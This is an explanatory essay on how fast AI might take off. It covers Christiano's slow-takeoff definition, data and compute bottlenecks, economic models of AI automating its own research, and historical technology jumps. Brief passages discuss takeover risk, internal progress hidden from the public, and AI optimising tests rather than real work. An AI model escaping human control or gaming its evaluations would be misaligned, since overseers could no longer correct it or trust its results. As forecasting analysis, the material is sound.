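In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano expected weaker AI systems to radically transform the world before anyone built powerful AGI. His reasoning is mostly economic. A machine that does most of a valuable job is worth a lot of money, and when many people are trying to build the complete version, somebody will sell a partial one first. Greenblatt argued in much the same way against Byrnes's idea of a hidden discovery.

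Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a full four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at about 3 per cent and takes more than twenty years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history by a wide margin. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", his essay argues that, for any given date of superintelligence, AI changes the world sooner if takeoff is slow.

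The definition can give odd results, as the forecaster Kokotajlo found when he applied its four-to-one ratio to the distant past. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the previous 1,200. This looks like a fast takeoff, though it technically doesn't count because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also been falling for two centuries before 1300, so the apparent acceleration may partly be a recovery.

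Christiano's view also implies that general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. If takeoff is fast, the figure could be almost anything lower, say from $10 million, for a very small project, up to $10 trillion. If each of the six factors of ten in that range is equally likely, reaching $1 billion without explosive growth rules out two of them, and reaching $100 billion rules out four. Slow takeoff requires revenue to pass through these levels, so its odds improve by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. Someone who started at 50 per cent would go to 60 and then 75.

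Byrnes rejects the calculation because he considers language models a different kind of software from strong AI, and his theory doesn't predict how well they sell. The revenue is good evidence only for people who already regard today's models as early versions of strong AI, and it is still far short of tens of trillions.

Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had by then joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but spoke as a private citizen. His main short-term worry was the automation of AI development itself, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little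 chance" of a transition that looks smooth. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

This forecast could come true without breaking the 2018 definition. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 but factories and power stations took until 2032 to catch up, world output might still double over four years before it doubled in one. The forecast would fit the reasoning behind the definition less well, because weaker systems would not have transformed the world beforehand. Takeoff would be nearly as fast as in sudden emergence, but in Christiano's account several parties would hold the technology, rather than one developer with a safe lead. He told Patel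 that new training methods spread loosely even in normal times and that thieves could take them quickly.

### Tasks with no quick check

AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts, while self-driving cars took decades. A chess program gets the result of each game almost at once, and it can lose a million games without hurting anyone. On the road, every attempt takes real time and a mistake can kill someone. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess because an AI can write many problems, keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, and train on those.

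Reed thinks most work is more like driving. He argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that for most tasks the training data contain advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He also doubts that developers can simulate the missing practice. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't judge whether its simulation is accurate, and some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until they choose. Developers would therefore have to deploy their AI across the economy, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, and both take time.

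Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get better at tests and little else. He named his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His evidence comes from SWE-Bench, a programming test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, so this result is fairly worrying for anyone who hopes to automate the checking of harder work.

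The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also stresses the consequences of mistakes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says they help explain why tools that write research reports have been more useful than agents that shop on the web. A wrong purchase costs the user money, which is more serious than the minute a reader loses to a weak paragraph.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that he expects AI to overcome the shortage of data quickly. He argues that it is possible to learn from very little data, since a teenager needs something like twenty hours of practice to learn to drive. The teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving, but very little of that time was driving practice. If an AI could learn law, games and drug discovery quickly, its learning method would probably work in other fields too, and developers would need only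 a small sample of real tasks to confirm it. Reed answers that nobody can tell a good learning method from a bad one without trying it on a wide range of real problems.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies more specifically that AI research has its own quick checks. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic data. People who know only machine learning can do that work, so automated researchers might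 do it too. Patel imagines them making all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year. Reed had cited Patel in May 2026 as an ally on the need for wide deployment, and by November Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

Patel's comparison concerns pre-training, where most of the raw material already exists. Reed says the missing records were never made, so better filtering can't recover them. Patel and Reed could both be right for a while, with AI research speeding up well before AI can run a company. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

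### Losses inside the loop

Even if AI research results can be checked quickly, progress might not keep accelerating. Lambert accepts that models already help to improve models. But for the process to keep accelerating, it has to run without people, bring larger gains each round, and not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction at each of these points, which is why he calls the process "lossy". He thinks that in hindsight the trend will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

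Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. People also decide which projects get the compute, and he doesn't expect that to change.

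He gives most weight to the falling value of extra agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then *n* workers speed the job up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). With *p* at 90 per cent, ten agents make the work 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and ten thousand make it just under ten times faster.

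That ceiling holds only if the last tenth of the job still takes as long as before. If that tenth is spent by a person choosing what to try next, and an AI learns to choose equally well in a tenth of the time, the ceiling rises from a tenfold speedup to a hundredfold one. Faster thinking hardly helps, though, if the time is spent waiting for an experiment to finish.

Some evidence suggests that AI can't yet do the choosing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a trial of whether leading agents could carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the trial with better models, which seems wise because the result may soon be out of date.

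### Slow organisations

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they classed AI with electricity and the internet. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard this delay as fixed, and they want to know whether computer-based testing could shorten it. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept that some such delays will remain. Transformer notes that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

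This argument is about AI's effects, but Kapoor and his co-authors expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Slow adoption would slow this improvement only if Reed is right that AI has to learn new abilities through use. If he is wrong, slow adoption could make sudden emergence more likely to surprise people, because fewer would be using the systems and noticing how good they had become.

### An education out of sight

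Even if a machine does have to be a pupil for a long time, its schooling can be very unlike a person's. Hall himself worked out that, if hardware kept improving at its historical rate, a human-level program would run a thousand times faster than a person within ten years. It could take a college course in ten minutes and do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (He also has it reading a book in one second, though a thousandth of five hours is eighteen seconds.)

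Many copies can also study at the same time. If a thousand copies practise for a week and the developer uses all their results to train one model, that model and every copy of it will have learned from nineteen years of practice.

Outsiders see only what the developer releases. Suppose a company's internal system improves by 20 per cent a month on some measure of ability, and the company releases a new version once a year. Progress inside the company is steady, but the public sees a system about nine times better than the last one. If automated research raises the monthly gain to 40 per cent, the next release is about 57 times better. This can look like sudden emergence from outside even if nobody has discovered a secret method.

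Some kinds of education, however, are hard to speed up. A thousand copies of a machine could run a thousand clinical trials at once, but if each trial takes five years, the results will still take five years. This kind of learning is also hard to hide, because a machine that learns to drive, sell or treat patients by practising needs roads, customers and patients. The public can therefore watch machines learn most of the tasks that Reed expects to be slow. Programming, mathematics and much of AI research need little beyond a data centre, so machines can learn them quickly and in private.

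A system that was brilliant at those things and mediocre at the rest would not be strong AI. Christiano thinks that might not matter, and in the interview with Patel he explained why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Reed expects such a system to fare about as well as he does at *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and it fails about five minutes into play. But he rarely gets to play, and a machine could play thousands of games against copies of itself. He and Davidson disagree about whether that would prepare it for real opponents, and nobody has tested it.

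Some people who expect slow development still take a faster path seriously. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

### Gradual growth that is too fast to follow

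Growth can also be smooth and public but still too fast for anyone to do much about it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might improve steadily for years and hardly affect total economic output until shortly before it transforms everything. A comment on the paper gives a simple example in which AI can replace people at any task and its output triples every year. The table keeps human output fixed at 100.

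| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It doubles within a single year only after those four years. This narrowly meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

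Suppose a government decides to act in year 2, when AI produces about a tenth as much as people do, and needs three years to pass a law and hire the staff to enforce it. The law takes effect in year 5, when AI produces three times as much as everyone on Earth. To have the law ready by year 2, the government would have had to start a year before the table begins, when AI's output was less than half a per cent of people's and few legislators would have seen a reason to act.

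These dates depend heavily on the pace of growth. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen. If AI output doubled each year, it would take more than six years to go from 1.2 to 100, rather than four. If it grew tenfold each year, it would take less than two. At that rate, a three-year lawmaking process that began when AI produced a tenth as much as people would end when it produced a hundred times as much, without any sudden jump in the curve.

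## What mathematical models of AI improving AI predict

According to Bostrom's ratio, progress accelerates when the effort going into AI research grows faster than the difficulty of improving AI. Economists have measured the same two quantities in farming, chip-making and drug development, and several groups have adapted the economists' equations to AI. The simplest version is short enough to work through by hand.

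### The simplest feedback model

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's AI research, and the company gets no new chips. Progress can then come only from better software. Let *S* stand for software efficiency, so that when *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. Let *R* stand for all the research done so far. The model has two rules:

1. *S* = *R*ʳ. The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles.
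2. The amount of research done each month is proportional to *S*, because doubling the efficiency lets twice as many automated researchers run on the same chips.

Under the first rule, *S* doubles when *R* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Under the second rule, there are also twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The growth rate is therefore multiplied by the inverse, 2^(1 − 1/*r*), each time *S* doubles. If *r* is one, growth stays steady. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if *r* is above one, and later if *r* is below one.

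Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with imaginary researchers who write papers at a steady rate. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, *r* is about 0.6 and progress fades. If it takes 1.5 times as many, *r* is about 1.7, which matches the fast case worked out for Bostrom's ratio. In that case, if the first doubling takes two months, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

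The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months. Forethought estimated that efficiency was doubling at roughly that rate in early 2025.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
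| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

If an estimate of *r* is too imprecise to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2, we can't use it to predict whether growth will fade or explode. Watching the first year wouldn't help much either. After twelve months, efficiency would have grown 3.6 times at an *r* of 0.8, 4 times at 1 and 4.4 times at 1.2. Published estimates of how much AI software improves in a year range from 1.5 times to 10 times, so measurement error would hide a difference this small. After two years the gap would be much easier to see, with growth of 9.5 times at 0.8 and 31 times at 1.2, but by then the faster case would be only a little over a year from its thousandfold gain.

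The length of the first doubling also matters. Automation would add a large number of researchers at once, before any feedback. The supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million working days of research per day, though this could be ten times too high or too low. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and models have used about 500,000 tokens per research task with an eight-hour limit. The estimate divides the first number by the second, and assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

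Forethought guesses that such a workforce might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. If it fell to one month, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long. A thousandfold gain would then take two years at an *r* of 0.8 and six months at 1.2. Growth can therefore be very fast for a while after automation even if *r* is below one and growth eventually fades.

### Estimating the returns to research

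Fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, so estimates of *r* come from research done by people. The usual method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles three times while total research effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates of this kind that Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, had made for several types of software. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought uses its judgement to raise the range to between 1 and 4, because the estimates mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after pre-training. It then cuts its best guess, also by judgement, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers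 made this progress while their supply of compute was growing and might have found much less without that growth. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 20 months at the top of that range and more than 500 years at the bottom.

A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues rely on, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values well below one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. If ideas from a neighbouring field drove some of the progress and that field was growing at a different pace, the estimates will be wrong in an unknown direction.

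Chan and colleagues use the averages from this work to calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, if nothing else got in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their equation adds a parameter to the simple model, λ, which describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. Their value is 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. That is odd, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, as Chan and colleagues point out. If λ is one and *r* stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months instead of 17. This doesn't change their conclusion, but it shows that the estimate also depends on λ, which gets far less attention than *r*.

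The estimates also have a deeper problem. They measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, but the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run and how good they are. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A very large number of mediocre researchers may never do the work of one genius, in which case gains in ability matter more than the equation allows.

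*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), collects newer figures, which still leave wide uncertainty. The lowest estimates of yearly efficiency gains are for pre-training, at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The highest is tenfold, for the whole development process. Staff numbers at leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. A 2.5-fold gain combined with the fastest staff growth gives an *r* of 0.83, and a tenfold gain with the slowest gives 3.3. If research effort has been growing as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the low end falls to 0.77.

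### Research that has to wait for experiments

The model so far includes only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Adding researchers helps only to the extent that thinking can replace experiments, for instance when researchers design better experiments or drop unpromising ones early.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of two will use four times as much compute per researcher. At an elasticity of zero, it will not change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

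The middle column of the table shows how much more research a company gets done when its research labour rises tenfold, its experiment compute stays the same, and the two inputs have equal weight. The right-hand column shows how long ten doublings take in the earlier example, where *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, if experiment compute never grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research done with ten times the labour | Ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 |
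|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 206 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 122 years |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 17 years |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 6 years |
| Experiments not needed | 10 times | 3 years |

Below an elasticity of one, there is a limit to how much research extra labour can add. At 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the research done each month, so growth fades even when *r* seemed high enough to make it explosive. The longest times in the table will not happen, because companies keep buying chips. If compute grows 3.3 times a year from chips alone, it will increase a thousandfold in under six years. But that growth depends on factories and power stations, which outsiders can observe.

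*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity using 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

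They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. These models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra labour is almost useless without more experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same proportion.

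The data are not enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which they acknowledge could make that estimate badly wrong. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments, which would make experiment compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity unless the true ratio changed over the decade.

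The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some improvements work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't remove the bottleneck. Automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as models grew, and nobody has shown whether they can.

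### Delays and partial automation

Training takes time as well as compute. At an *r* of 2, the tenth doubling in the first table lasts eight days, but a leading training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in ability and the faster research that results. It also allows for further progress getting harder as ability rises.

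Forethought expects the time needed to train new models to delay an intelligence explosion, not prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to train a better model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish training in a third of the time. Progress can keep accelerating as long as each training run is shorter than the last. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Both methods seem plausible for the first few rounds, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either can go.

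The simple model also assumes that AI already does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do at first. Better technology both gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. Running more copies of an AI does little for the tasks it can't do, so an explosion depends heavily on shrinking that share. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could still prevent an explosion that the equations allow.

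In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress before full automation accelerates without more staff or chips if the product of three numbers is above one. The first is the returns to research, the second is how much research effort rises when AI ability rises by 1 per cent, and the third is how much ability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If these were 1.4, 0.5 and 1, the product would be 0.7, so AI would speed up research but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

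By their rough calibration, self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, so the feedback loop would have to become about two-thirds stronger. They think it has been strengthening lately and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

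Even if AI's self-improvement crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. If AI can improve only a part of development that uses half the compute, Amdahl's law limits the overall efficiency gain to a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also show that AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at the broader work that matters to the economy. This fits Reed's expectation that a system improving itself in isolation will do well at tests and little else.

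### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published the first detailed model of this kind in January 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes it at length. Davidson measured every AI system by the "effective compute" used to train it, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He then asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

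The answer depends first on how far apart those two points are. Davidson guessed that full automation would need between ten times and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely around ten thousand times. Two feedback loops then speed up progress. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for more chips, and AI takes over more and more of the research on software and chips.

One of Davidson's examples shows how strong the second loop could be. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed that by the time human-level AI arrived, a doubling would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company that could train such a system could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of its training chips. He estimated that the first doubling would take about a month, though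 dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million copies gives about two weeks.

His model also limits how much extra labour can raise output, because AI can't do some tasks and others need physical equipment. He based this limit on a value from similar parts of the economy, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. With equal weights, ten times the labour would then yield 2.3 times the output, and no amount of labour could more than quadruple it. Growth could still take off in his model because AI kept taking over tasks and the supply of chips kept growing.

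The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Davidson gave each a range of possible values and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The typical result was about three years from 20 per cent of jobs to 100 per cent, with human-level AI in 2043. He expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after that. The dates changed easily with the assumptions, but the acceleration disappeared only with very strong bottlenecks, very low gains from adding researchers, or his "conservative" settings for many parameters at once.

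Parts of the model dated quickly. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, but Astral Codex Ten asked in 2023 whether they already had. The blog also suspected that people who build models with this many adjustable numbers keep changing the numbers until the answer looks sensible, which in 2023 meant human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s. It was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no popular answer to match.

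### The AI Futures Model

The best-known current model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. It covers both when strong AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. It follows a leading company whose compute and staff grow over time, and divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding, together with experiment compute, determines how many experiments the company can run. Research taste is the judgement to choose experiments worth running.

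The main milestones come in this order:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI has better research taste than the best people as well, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI, then superintelligence.**

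The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute the first milestone takes. This estimate originally came from time horizon, the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The horizon has been doubling regularly, but it isn't clear how long it must be before a company no longer needs human coders, or whether each doubling will be easier than the last.

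The second uncertainty can shift the forecast by years. Suppose an Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the first takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, it arrives in 40 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it arrives in 26 months, and if each takes 10 per cent more, in 64. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model does not use this parameter, but it also does not separate taste from coding, so it can estimate an arrival date but not what happens afterwards.

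In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizon has "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, their preferred method, is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. In the simplest version, they subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months, so a poor starting measurement has a fairly modest effect on the forecast. The doubling time matters more, since doubling every ten months instead of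 five would double the wait.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods assume that a recent trend will continue, so they could all be wrong together. The researchers also choose different inputs for the same model, so their median dates for an Automated Coder differ by up to 26 months, and their estimates of the latest plausible date differ by decades.

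The August version also simulates the company's training runs, because many software improvements have no effect until the company trains a model with them. Adding these runs, which an earlier version left out, made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

### What the equations leave out

These models are most useful for showing which quantities matter. For decades, people argued mostly by analogy about whether self-improvement would run away. They can now say that the answer depends on *r*, on how well thinking can replace experiments, on how long training takes and on which tasks still need people, and they can try to measure these.

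A model can't account for a method that nobody has thought of yet. Davidson assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. If someone found a method like the one Byrnes imagines, needing far less compute than language models, most of the model's parameters would describe the wrong technology. Davidson acknowledged that he had largely assumed this possibility away. The absence of a sudden jump in a long simulation is therefore not evidence against one, because the equations can't produce one.

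The models can't predict a political halt either. Lifland and colleagues state that their forecasts assume developers go as fast as technically feasible, but governments might restrict training, or a war might cut off chip supplies. Forethought suggests that people might instead slow AI down whenever progress seems too fast and loosen the rules whenever it seems too slow, as many countries did with restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Growth could then stay close to steady, even though the equations make such a balance between fading and exploding look very unlikely.

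The predictions are also least reliable where they are most extreme. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations on industries growing by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than growth in an intelligence explosion. When an equation predicts infinite efficiency in a finite time, that is a sign that it has stopped describing anything real. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that friction would eventually slow such growth, producing an S-shaped curve, but they say that nobody knows when the slowdown will come. Two doublings would be a useful improvement in software, but ten would be a thousandfold improvement, which could happen before anyone knew that the growth had a limit.

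Better data could narrow some of these ranges fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the models' main assumptions and keep comparing predictions with results, as people already do with climate models. Much of the information they would need is inside AI companies. The central quantity in the feedback loop is the share of their research budgets that these companies spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on it and found none.

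## How often technologies and AI systems make sudden jumps

Equations that describe only smooth growth can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden jump is, so we need evidence from past technologies and from experiments on AI models. The record of past technologies covers thousands of years, but most of it has little to do with AI. The experiments are far more relevant, but they cover only a few years and none of them involved strong AI.

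### Ten jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how long the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years. Then, around 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which is 62.5 metres tall. Reaching that height would have taken another 43,000 years if heights had kept rising by the same number of metres per century, or about 11,500 if they had kept rising by the same percentage. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on how a researcher extrapolates the earlier trend.

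*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends examined this way. Ten events each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and stood clearly outside any plausible reading of the trend. Five more equalled between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess line by at least ten years, but on trends so noisy or short that this wasn't very surprising.

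| Event | What changed |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | A short message from New York to London, from over a week to less than a day |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship weight, to about five times the previous record |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height a man-made object had reached, from about 1 mile to 25 |
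| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, to about four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span, to nearly twice the previous record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram, from about 2 times that of TNT to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Sending a weapon from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

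Some of these jumps came from steady progress that didn't affect the record until the technology could do the whole task. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it couldn't compete with liners because it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When their range reached 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all of that extra speed. Grace thinks an observer could likewise have predicted the missile jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes and working out how fast a rocket must travel to cross an ocean.

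Other jumps happened because somebody decided to build something very large. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* apparently because he thought it would be good, and its owners never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun was a poor weapon, and the Germans may have built it mainly to frighten Parisians. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of individual products, such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend in everything else it looked at. Features that few buyers care about leave more room for one enthusiast to break the record by a wide margin, but buyers clearly do care how capable AI is.

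Many famous inventions caused no sudden jump. Penicillin, for example, was barely more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take, and American deaths from the disease were already falling quickly.

On average, each trend had one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, AI has about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next ten years. But large jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as an ordinary technology makes in several centuries, 1 per cent is probably too low, because there would be many more opportunities for a large jump.

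However, the sample is biased toward jumps. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, and it paid members of the public for suggestions. According to Discover, it asked them for sources and, ideally, measurements over time. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large jump, and Grace says this share is at best an upper limit for technologies in general.

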